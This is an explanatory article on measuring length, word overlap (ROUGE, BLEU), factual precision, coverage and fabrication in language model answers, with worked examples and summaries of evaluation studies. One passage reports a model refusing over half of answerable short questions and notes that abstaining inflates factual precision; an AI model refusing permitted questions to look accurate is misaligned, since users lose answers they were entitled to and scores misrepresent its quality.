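# Measuring length, factual accuracy and fabrication together in language model outputs

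## What length, overlap, coverage and fabrication measure

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Changing the prompt (the text the model receives) or a setting that controls how the model picks tokens can change several properties of the answer at once. The answer may get longer or shorter, and its wording may move closer to or further from a reference text, which is an answer a person wrote for comparison. It may contain more of the facts the question calls for, and also more fabricated statements. Researchers score each of these properties separately, and the better of two answers on one score may be the worse on another.

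Suppose a complete answer to a question should contain ten facts. Answer A has 60 words (360 characters) and makes 5 claims, where a claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information. The evidence supports all 5 claims, and they cover 5 of the ten facts. Answer B has 200 words (1,200 characters) and makes 20 claims. The evidence supports 16 of them, and the model made up the other 4. B covers 8 of the ten facts, and its remaining supported claims are true but not among the ten.

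| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision (supported claims ÷ all claims) | 5/5 = 1.0 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| Factual coverage (reference facts covered ÷ all reference facts) | 5/10 = 0.5 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Fabricated claims per answer | 0 | 4 |
| Fabricated claims per 100 words | 0 | 2 |

A is better on precision and both fabrication counts, and B is better on coverage. Someone who will act on every sentence without checking has reason to prefer A, while an editor who checks everything and mainly worries about missing something may prefer B.

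Real models produce similar pairs. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) gave six models 200 questions from LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest coverage of the six (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%), with roughly 60 claims per answer. Llama-3.1-8B made about half as many claims, with lower coverage (30.3%) but higher precision (35.9%). Higher coverage doesn't have to mean lower precision, though. GPT-4o-mini came within two points of Gemini's coverage and had the highest precision of the six (38.6%), with only about 38 claims per answer.

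### Length and verbosity

Output length is a count of words, tokens or characters. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have different token counts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures length in characters.

Their interest is in verbosity, the part of an answer's length beyond what the question needs, and measuring it takes a baseline. For each of 304 prompts they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest response that is still correct, clear and complete enough for a typical user. The score for a prompt is then

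excess length = max(0, characters in the answer − characters in the baseline).

The baseline answer to the question of which planet is the largest in the solar system is "Jupiter", which is seven characters long. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all added diameters and comparisons of size or mass. These additions were correct, but every character of them counts as excess because verbosity in this sense does not depend on accuracy.

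Without a baseline, the lengths of A and B do not show which of them is verbose. If 300 characters would have been enough, A has an excess of 60 and B of 900. If a sufficient answer must contain all ten facts and takes 700 characters, B's excess falls to 500 and A's to zero, although A leaves out half of what the reader needed. The formula gives a perfect score to any answer that is too short. Borisov and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing prompts so easy that they expect almost any model to answer correctly, and by rewriting or dropping prompts on which their reviewers kept disagreeing about the baseline. Reviewers would find it much harder to agree on a baseline for a question with ten reference facts. The term "verbosity" is also used more loosely, as in Microsoft's documentation of a setting by that name that makes responses more or less concise without using a baseline.

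### Overlap with a reference text

An overlap score compares the words of an answer with the words of a reference text. ROUGE, which began as a score for summaries, is among the most common. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words, and a repeated word counts no more often than it occurs in both texts. It yields three figures:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
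- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Word-overlap F1 can score a false answer above a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932", the answer "The bridge opened in 1952 after long delays" gets the date wrong but contains four of the reference's five words ("the", "bridge", "opened" and "in"). Its precision is 4/8 = 0.5, its recall is 4/5 = 0.8, and its F1 is 0.62. "Traffic first crossed it in 1932" is a fair paraphrase with the right date, but it shares only "in" and "1932" with the reference, so its precision is 2/6, its recall is 2/5 and its F1 is 0.36.

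Adding words to a summary can raise recall or leave it unchanged, but it lowers precision unless the words match the reference, so it matters whether a paper reports recall, precision or F1. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) scored the same set of news summaries under different conventions. Reporting recall instead of full-text F1, now the usual choice, raised ROUGE-1 by 10.88 points. The average gap between the five leading models on the same news dataset was 0.50 points. Grusky also reviewed 2,834 papers that used ROUGE and found that only 5% listed the settings behind their scores.

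Despite their similar names, ROUGE precision and recall count words, while factual precision and factual recall count claims and facts.

### Factual precision and factual coverage

Counting claims avoids the problem in the bridge example. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out the method that most later work follows. It splits an answer into atomic facts (the paper's term for claims), checks each against a chosen source of knowledge, and calculates the share that the source supports. A model's score is the average of that share over the prompts it answered. The method scores claims rather than sentences because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in the study.

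Factual precision ignores refusals and omissions, which matters when comparing short and long answers. Refusals are left out of the average, so a model that declines the hard questions can score higher than one that attempts them. In the biographies Min and colleagues collected, ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts with a factual precision of 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an older model, answered 99.5% with a factual precision of 42.5%. Min and colleagues presume that abstaining helped ChatGPT. They also acknowledge that, because omissions don't lower the score, an answer consisting of one safe sentence can have a factual precision of 1.0.

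Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, define factual coverage, or factual recall, as the number of relevant facts an answer covers divided by the number it covers plus the number it misses. *LongRecall* (2025) uses the same ratio and lets several claims jointly cover one fact. Dejl and colleagues argue that in sensitive fields an omission can do as much harm as a falsehood.

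Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts that belong in the answer. The invented example has ten such facts, but for a real question nobody can say with authority what they are. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge this and measure coverage against a fixed collection of texts, which they assume contains everything important. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents for each question, extract facts from them, and have a language model rate every fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience, which lets them weight coverage by importance. Suppose the five facts that A covers have a weight of 1 each and the other five a weight of 0.25 each, and that B covers A's five plus three of the others. Weighted coverage is 5/6.25 = 0.8 for A and 5.75/6.25 = 0.92 for B, so weighting alone reduces the gap from 0.30 to 0.12.

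Some benchmarks combine precision and completeness in one score, such as F1@K, which is based on factual precision and the number of supported claims up to a target K.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence it is checked against. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as correspondence to real-world knowledge, so an output can pass either test and fail the other. If a document gives the wrong year for a treaty, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but not factual, while one that corrects the year without saying so is factual but not faithful.

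"Hallucination", the field's usual word for fabrication, does not fit this distinction neatly. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to separate it from factual error altogether. By their definition, a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its input (an intrinsic hallucination) or with its training data (an extrinsic one). A model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training has therefore made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Separating the two is useful because teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge. The separation is harder to maintain in practice. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it, and for long answers they count the claims that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues count the same thing and call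 it factual precision. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across such benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

### Ways of counting fabrication

The narrowest count includes only claims that the evidence contradicts. Jafari and colleagues call the share of such claims the contradiction rate. It counts a wrong birth year when the evidence gives the right one, but not an invented claim that the evidence doesn't address. If the evidence contradicts one of B's four fabricated claims and doesn't address the other three, B's contradiction rate is 1/20, or 0.05.

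A wider count includes every claim that the evidence doesn't support, which for B gives 4/20, or 0.2. This adds claims the evidence doesn't address, including true ones. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, a search-based system. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13, including a claim that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023 (it was 2020). Another 7 were unsupported because the relevant page didn't mention something, such as charitable donations that the actor Kang Ji-hwan may or may not have made. The rest were mostly subjective statements and annotator mistakes. Studies also define "not supported" differently. Min and colleagues include contradictions, while Jafari and colleagues exclude them and found "not supported" to be the largest category for every model and dataset they tested.

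The evidence available to a checker can affect the measured support rate more than the model's behavior does. Min and colleagues and Jafari and colleagues both tested biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues' human annotators found support for 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims, while Jafari and colleagues' automatic pipeline found support for 13.3% of the claims of GPT-4o-mini, a later model. The pipeline consulted only the passages it had retrieved, so it probably lacked the evidence to confirm many true claims. That is a more likely explanation for the gap than a large increase in fabrication, and automatic checkers also make errors. The share of unsupported claims is therefore best read as an upper estimate of fabrication, and the share of contradicted claims as a lower estimate.

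A third approach needs no evidence to check answers against, because it asks about things that do not exist. Bang and colleagues made up animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by recombining parts of real names (such as "Penapis lusitanica"), had language models invent businesses, events and products, and asked 13 models to describe them. A description that treats the thing as real is a fabrication, and the share of questions that get one is the false acceptance rate. It ranged from 6.9% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86.4% for Mistral-7B. The kind of name also made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the recombined names and 18.7% of the invented businesses, events and products.

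The false acceptance rate can rank models quite differently from the other measures. GPT-4o had the highest factual precision of the 13 models on long answers about real subjects, at 71.0%, but it accepted 42.3% of nonexistent subjects as real. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest false acceptance rate, with a precision of only 56.9%. Its low rate partly reflects caution, because it also refused 56.8% of short questions that did have answers, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o. The rate is also calculated per question, not per claim, so an answer with one invented sentence counts the same as a page of invented claims.

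The choice of denominator also affects the score. Padding B with 200 words of pleasantries lowers its fabricated claims per 100 words from 2 to 1. Adding 20 obvious truths raises its factual precision from 0.8 to 36/40, or 0.9. B contains the same four fabrications in both cases. Neither change affects a count of fabrications per answer, but that count tends to penalise long answers because they make more claims.

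### What the generation settings do

Most experiments on these measures change either the instructions or how the model picks tokens. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer supplies alongside the user's message, such as "answer in two sentences". According to OpenAI's programming reference page *Create a model response*, system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's. The model may still follow a system prompt only loosely.

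Temperature and top-p sampling change how a model chooses each token, without using any evidence about what is true. The model gives every candidate token a probability. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for calling models, allows temperatures from 0 to 2. Top-p sampling limits the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the third candidate drops out and the first two share its probability in proportion to their own.

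An output token limit caps the length of a response but doesn't make it concise. When a response reaches the cap, it stops, and OpenAI marks it as incomplete. Cutting B off after 60 words may end it mid-sentence, and the result need not resemble A. The cap also covers reasoning tokens, the working that some models produce before they answer, so a model that reasons at length can have few tokens left for the visible answer.

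Some recent models no longer let the user set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* tells developers that the model ignores temperature and top-p, and LiteLLM, a tool for calling many models through one interface, warns that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value but the default. Borisov and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5 variants. They set the temperature to 0 where they could and used the provider's default elsewhere, so the models on their leaderboard did not all run at the same temperature.

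## Scoring overlap with a reference text and correcting for length

Researchers have criticized overlap scores for about as long as they have used them, but they keep using them because they are practical. Computing one takes only two texts and a counting rule. The same texts and settings always give the same score, whereas a language model acting as a judge may give a different one after an update. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how much the choice of reference changes a score, attributes the popularity of overlap scores to their simplicity, low computing requirements, reproducibility and relative ease of adaptation to other languages. It also surveys summarization papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024. ROUGE appeared in 79% of them. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings instead of the words themselves, was the second most common score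 that needs a reference, at 44%. ROUGE dates from 2004, so a researcher can in principle compare a current system with one built twenty years ago, as long as the papers on both systems list their settings.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best recent evidence in favor of overlap. The researchers took 889 pairs of chatbot answers for which a user had picked a winner, and scored both answers with BLEU, an overlap score first developed for machine translation. Other language models wrote the references. With five references per prompt, the user's choice had the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. Two reward models, neural networks trained to predict human preferences, matched the user's choice in roughly 76% to 78% of pairs, and always picking the longer answer matched it in 65.1%. The fastest version of BLEU took 0.8 milliseconds per answer, compared with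 39 for the smaller reward model. The researchers also trained models to maximize BLEU. On two of three question sets, a claim checker gave one of these models higher factual scores than the same model trained with a reward model, and on the third the scores were similar.

These results depend heavily on good references. With a single reference from a very small model, agreement with users fell to 60.9%, lower than always picking the longer answer would achieve. With references from Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, agreement reached only 69.5%, probably because the references were 4.5 times as long as the answers.

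References written by people are also a problem, because the choice of reference can change how systems rank. *References Matter* ranked 20 summarizers 100 times, each time drawing one human reference per article at random. The average correlation between two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.38 for BLEU and 0.79 for BERTScore. The human summaries didn't resemble one another much. They averaged 28.5 out of 100 when scored against each other with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

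### How length enters the score

ROUGE recall favors long outputs and ROUGE precision favors short ones, as *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns. BLEU is a precision score, so it needs a separate defense against very short outputs. It calculates precision for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies that by a brevity penalty:

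- brevity penalty = 1, if c > r
- brevity penalty = exp(1 − r/c), if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output. Against a 100-word reference, an 80-word output has a penalty of exp(1 − 100/80) = 0.78, and a 50-word output has a penalty of exp(1 − 100/50) = 0.37.

Suppose a 50-word output copies half of a 100-word reference word for word. Its precision is perfect, but the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score to 0.37. A 200-word output that contains the whole reference plus 100 unrelated words gets no brevity penalty, so its precision and BLEU score are both about 0.5. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.67 for both outputs. Both metrics penalize outputs that are too short or too long, but here only BLEU penalizes the short output more than the long one.

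Length was a smaller problem in summarization until about 2015, when researchers still usually asked every system for a summary of the same length, cut off anything beyond it, and reported ROUGE recall. Neural summarizers then began to choose their own lengths. In 2016 Nallapati and colleagues proposed switching to F1, because "full-length recall favors longer summaries" and F1 can penalize them. Other researchers followed with little discussion, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, lists F1 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as the most commonly reported configuration.

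### Normalizing by a random summary

F1 scores still depend on summary length. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, varied the length of summaries from four systems on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with reference summaries. One system took an article's opening sentences, one took random sentences, one (TextRank) took the most central sentences, and one was a neural model. For all four, F1 rose steeply at first and declined gradually beyond roughly 100 words. The 16 published systems they then compared produced summaries averaging between 43 and 85 words, a range where F1 is still rising. F1 therefore tends to reward extra length in that range, although Nallapati and colleagues had recommended it as a way to penalize it.

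The random system has no skill at choosing content, so its scores show how large the effect of length is. Its ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words, a gain of about five points on the usual 100-point scale. Sun and colleagues therefore divide a system's F1 by the F1 of a random system with the same average length. A result of 1.40 means the system's F1 is 40% higher than the random system's. Some of their results are below.

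| System | Average length (words) | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random system's F1 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent extractive model, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
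| Latent extractive model | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |

Normalizing for length changes several conclusions. TextRank looks better with a 70-word limit than with a 50-word limit on plain F1, but worse after normalization. Compressing the latent extractive model's sentences appears to hurt on plain F1 but to help after normalization. The baseline of taking the article's first three sentences, which many neural systems had failed to beat, drops below the pointer-generator. Bottom-up does well with or without normalization, so length doesn't explain its lead. Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between length and score falls from 0.50 to about 0.21.

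Sun and colleagues considered penalizing any departure from the reference's length, much as BLEU penalizes short outputs, but decided against it because that would assume the reference has the ideal length. They acknowledge that their own method is biased toward short summaries, which can more easily beat the random system by a large percentage. An improvement of 0.05 in F1 is a 20% gain over the random system at 43 words but a 17% gain at 85. The method also needs a source document to draw random sentences from, and an open question to a chatbot doesn't come with one.

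Human ratings also depended on length. In a pilot study, paid online workers rated six systems' summaries of 60 news articles on scales of 1 to 7. The average length of a system's summaries had a correlation of 0.96 with its informativeness rating. Sun and colleagues conclude that people rate short summaries better on verbosity but longer ones better overall.

The evidence for the verbosity part is weak. In a follow-up, workers rated the opening sentences of articles at four lengths. Informativeness rose steadily, from 4.13 for the shortest version to 5.22 for the longest. The verbosity ratings, on which a higher number means less verbose, were 4.58, 4.35, 4.42 and 4.32. The shortest version scored best, but the ratings did not worsen steadily with length. Across the six systems, longer summaries tended to get better verbosity ratings (a correlation of 0.73, not statistically significant).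 The wording may have contributed, because workers rated how efficiently a summary conveyed the main point, and a very short summary can miss that point.

### Adjusting toward the reference's length

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tested 14 scores for length bias, using summaries from three models on news stories, how-to articles and Reddit posts. After grouping the summaries by the length of the source and of the reference, they found that longer summaries still scored higher on most of the 14. Because longer summaries might simply be better, they then paired each reference with a summary of some other text, which removes any link between length and quality. The effect weakened, but every score except BERTScore still rose with length on at least one of the three datasets.

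The size and direction of the bias varied by metric and dataset. For the shuffled summaries, moving up ten percentiles in length added 0.46 points to ROUGE-1 on news, 0.86 on how-to articles and 0.30 on Reddit posts. chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, rose by 0.63 to 0.95 points. ROUGE-3 and ROUGE-4, which count matches of three and four words in a row, barely changed except on how-to articles. BERTScore fell by 0.42 to 1.12 points. Guo and Vosoughi suggest this is because meaning becomes diluted in longer text.

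Their correction uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. For each of the 14 scores they train a network on five variables: the summarization model, the lengths of the source, the reference and the summary, and the score itself. The network then makes two predictions for a summary with score s. The first, g, is the expected score at the summary's actual length. The second, r, is the expected score if the summary were as long as its reference. The adjusted score is

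s − α × s × (g − r) / g

where α sets how much of the difference to remove. Removing all of it would go too far, because some longer summaries score higher for good reasons. If s is 40, g is 42 and r is 38, an α of 0.25 lowers the score to 39.0, and an α of 1 lowers it to 36.2. (The paper's text divides by r instead of g at one point, which in this example changes the first result by 0.1.)

Guo and Vosoughi tested the method by ranking 14 summarization models by each score and comparing the rankings with human ratings of coherence. At an α of 0.25, the adjustment raised the rank correlation by 0.1 on average. It gave the best result for 11 of the 14 scores and reduced agreement for only one, while the normalization of Sun and colleagues reduced it for five. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Guo and Vosoughi tried nine values of α on the same human ratings they used to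 report the improvement. The method also treats the reference's length as the standard, which is the assumption Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid. A coherent summary can be false, so better agreement with coherence ratings is only weak evidence that a score measures accuracy.

### Learned translation metrics

Machine translation has moved further toward scores that neural networks learn from human ratings, and long outputs tend to get lower scores there. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested four metrics that judge a translation without a reference: two trained networks and two that prompt a Gemini model to find errors. The researchers took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treat as error-free, and joined consecutive segments of one or two sentences until each text had five. Adding correct text should not lower a quality score,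 yet all four metrics gave lower scores to the longer texts in every language. The largest drop was 8.5 points on a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4, so length alone could reduce a score as much as two minor errors.

The bias was weaker when the metrics compared a shorter and a longer translation of the same text. For pairs that two bilingual reviewers considered equally good, the trained networks scored the shorter version higher in 50% to 60% of cases on average, compared with 50% for an unbiased metric.

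Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which contain few long translations without errors. A network trained on them learns to treat length as a sign of error. Larger versions of one metric were no less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying its prediction by the length, reduced the bias in texts of more than three segments. Access to a reference also reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A correction designed for ROUGE would make these metrics worse, because it lowers the scores of long outputs, which these metrics already score too low.

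### Why overlap does not detect fabrication

Some studies estimate fabrication from overlap, on the theory that a summary whose words match its source can't contain much that the model made up. For example, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six models summarize eight abstracts of yeast biotechnology papers under seven prompts, which gave 336 summaries. Four of the prompts repeated one or two sentences of the abstract after the full text. The repeated sentences were either "key" sentences, chosen automatically as the closest in meaning to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion", or sentences picked at random from the rest. The study then compared each summary with its abstract using three ROUGE variants and three other similarity scores.

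| Prompt | Average of the six scores |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" (the baseline) | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Request for a concise abstract with five named sections | 0.576 |
| Baseline plus one key sentence | 0.594 |
| Baseline plus one random sentence | 0.646 |
| Baseline plus two key sentences | 0.632 |
| Baseline plus two random sentences | 0.680 |

Repeating sentences raised all three ROUGE scores significantly, whether the sentences were key or random. Jaaouine and King present this as a practical way to reduce hallucinations, but they did not check the summaries for made-up content, and copying explains the results at least as well. Because the abstract was the reference, a model that returned it unchanged would get a perfect score. Repeating key sentences also helped less than repeating random ones, when it should have helped more if repetition worked by drawing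 attention to the important content.

A second comparison in the same study supports the same conclusion. Jaaouine and King scored the summaries against the two key sentences alone. The average score was 0.363 for the baseline, 0.411 when those two sentences were repeated, and 0.502 when two other sentences were repeated. Repeating other sentences seems unlikely to help a model report the key ones more accurately, but it could raise the score if repetition leads models to reproduce more of the whole abstract, including the key sentences.

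More copying could still mean less fabrication, since a sentence copied word for word from the source is faithful to it, but the scores can't show whether it does. Adding 50 words copied from the abstract to a 100-word summary with one invented result raises the overlap but leaves the invented result in place. Length may also explain the low score of the "concise abstract" prompt, since a shorter summary shares fewer words with the full abstract even if every word is accurate.

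Overlap scores can also be high despite a serious error. Suppose the reference reads "The engineered strain produced 12 grams of ethanol per litre after 48 hours, twice as much as the unmodified strain." A summary that changes only 12 to 120 shares 19 of 20 words with it, for a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.95. A summary that stops after "48 hours" is entirely true but scores lower, with a recall of 13/20 and an F1 of 0.79. In a 200-word abstract, the wrong number would lower ROUGE-1 by only half a point out of 100. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) warned that high overlap elsewhere in a text can hide small factual changes.

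Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, tested how factual errors affect the scores of film summaries. They had GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of the reference summaries by replacing a few words. The overlap score, ROUGE-L, fell from 100 to 81.6, while their own score, which checks claims against the script, fell from 95.4 to 40.8. Overlap was bound to stay high because they deliberately kept the edits small, but a fluent model's errors can be just as small.

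Results for errors that models make on their own are more mixed. Jeong and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of factual accuracy. On short stories, ROUGE-L correlated with the ratings at 0.31, compared with 0.19 for FActScore, the claim-based method of Min and colleagues. On summaries of whole books, ROUGE-L's correlation was −0.18, so more accurate summaries tended to score slightly lower. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) reports correlations between −0.19 and 0.14 for ROUGE and three types of error, and summaries with more hallucinated content tended to score slightly higher. One likely reason is that people who write reference summaries also add background knowledge that isn't in the source.

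Using overlap to decide which answers are false can also distort research on hallucination detectors. Developers have often used ROUGE to label answers as right or wrong, then measured how well a detector predicts those labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced the ROUGE labels with ones from a language model that agrees better with human judgment, and the detectors' measured performance dropped sharply. ROUGE had passed false answers that shared words with the reference and failed correct ones that used other words or had a different length.

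Correcting for length would not have separated the correct sentence about the yeast strain from the version with the wrong number, because both have the same length. Dividing both scores by the same random baseline leaves the false version's score at 95% of the true one's. The Bayesian adjustment also treats them alike, because its predictions depend on the length of the text and which model wrote it, not on what the text claims. These methods can fix comparisons between systems that write at different lengths, such as TextRank under two different word limits. Researchers also adjust factual scores for length, but they must first have a way to score factual accuracy.

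Sun and colleagues' random system copies whole sentences from the article, so it makes nothing up. Its normalized score is 1.0 by definition, and every other system in their table scores higher. Some of those systems write new sentences and can introduce errors that the random system can't, but the normalized score doesn't measure whether they did.

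## Checking an answer claim by claim

Overlap scores can miss a wrong word that makes a sentence false, so many researchers check each claim against evidence instead. Suppose an answer about the director Fernando Meirelles contains the sentence "His film City of God received four Academy Award nominations and won two." The film did receive four nominations but won none, so a claim checker can mark the first claim as correct and the second as false.

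ChatGPT's biographies in the study by Min and colleagues averaged 4.4 claims per sentence, so judging whole sentences would be simpler but would lose detail. When annotators can label a sentence "partially supported", they tend to disagree about what that means. A strict rule that every part must be right gives the Meirelles sentence a zero, the same score as a sentence that is entirely wrong.

### The procedure on one sentence

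Most checkers follow the same steps, and a language model usually carries out all of them except the search.

1. Split the sentence into claims: "He directed City of God", "The film received four Academy Award nominations" and "The film won two Academy Awards".
2. Make each claim self-contained, because nobody can look up "the film". The third claim becomes "The 2002 film City of God won two Academy Awards".
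3. Retrieve evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia or the results of a web search.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim. Here it supports the first two but not the third.

Factual precision is then 2/3, or 0.67.

Errors can enter at every step. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example of excessive splitting, in which one statement about Longwood House became four claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world", and so was counted four times. Other sentences lose their meaning when split. If a model writes that a championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist, the victory and the reputation may both be real even if the victory did not solidify the reputation.

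Judging claims without searching for evidence is much less reliable. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from biographies it had written, its judgments put factual precision at 90.1% without any evidence and 65.1% with retrieved Wikipedia passages. Human annotators put it at 58.3%.

### Four checkers

Min and colleagues' FActScore checks every claim in a biography against Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the original method's assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. FActScore's automatic version doesn't replace pronouns and can miss evidence on other pages. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director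 of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because the director appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim to be self-contained, discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim. Discarding irrelevant claims can change a score considerably. In Min and colleagues' human annotation of Perplexity AI, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", and the rest were refusals. The system scored 71.5% with irrelevant claims counted against it, and would have scored about 85% without them.

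Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for answers that mix facts with opinions, advice or fiction. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor receives each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query. It found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies written by GPT-4 and 0.03 in the model's short stories.

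Three raters compared VeriScore's extracted claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison favored VeriScore, since the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked.

BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' checker, looks in Wikipedia first. If the retrieved page doesn't support a claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained, runs one Google search and reads the top five results.

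| Checker | Claims it checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | All | Wikipedia |
| SAFE (2024) | All except those it considers irrelevant | Five Google searches per claim by default |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable claims only | One Google search per claim, up to ten results |
| BAFE (2025) | All | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed |

### Agreement with human labels

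Zhao and colleagues tested three of these checkers on 786 claims from 18 biographies by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B. Three annotators with full internet access labeled each claim, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

| Checker | Agreement with human labels | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
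| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

BAFE's own developers ran this comparison, and an independent test might show a smaller advantage. Its lead over SAFE is 38 of the 786 claims, all from a small number of answers of one type. FActScore's figure is low partly because it estimates whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the annotators could use any website. When FActScore correctly marks a true claim as unsupported by Wikipedia, the comparison counts this as an error. SAFE would also take less time if it checked claims in parallel.

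A plausible explanation for BAFE's advantage over SAFE is that search results show short snippets that often lack context, and more searches don't necessarily bring more information. When SAFE checked the claim that *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, its searches kept returning the line "75 wins & 50 nominations", which counts awards of all kinds. SAFE took the 50 to be Academy Award nominations and rejected a true claim. BAFE's single search found a page that gave the right number.

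BAFE passes a claim if either source appears to support it, so false claims are also more likely to pass than they would be with one source. If each check wrongly accepted 5% of false claims, and the two erred independently, together they would accept nearly 10%. An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether most of a checker's mistakes come from accepting false claims.

People don't always agree on the labels either. The three annotators were unanimous on 685 of the 786 claims (87%). Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disputed claims and attributed only about a quarter of the disagreements to mistakes. The most common cause was a difference over how strictly to read a claim. For example, annotators could disagree on whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" if he defended it from invaders while its economy struggled.

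A checker can estimate a model's average score well while getting many individual claims wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Min and colleagues' best estimator for ChatGPT's biographies, built on a small LLaMA model, came within 0.4 points of the human score. Using ChatGPT as the judge was more accurate on individual claims but less accurate on the average, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The LLaMA estimator's score for Perplexity AI was 9.9 points too low, so an estimator that is accurate for one model may not be accurate for another.

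### Why biography scores range from 13% to 94%

With BAFE as the checker, GPT-4o's biographies had a factual precision between 90.5% and 94.5%, depending on the length Zhao and colleagues requested. The 13.3% that Jafari and colleagues reported for GPT-4o-mini comes from biographies of the same 183 people.

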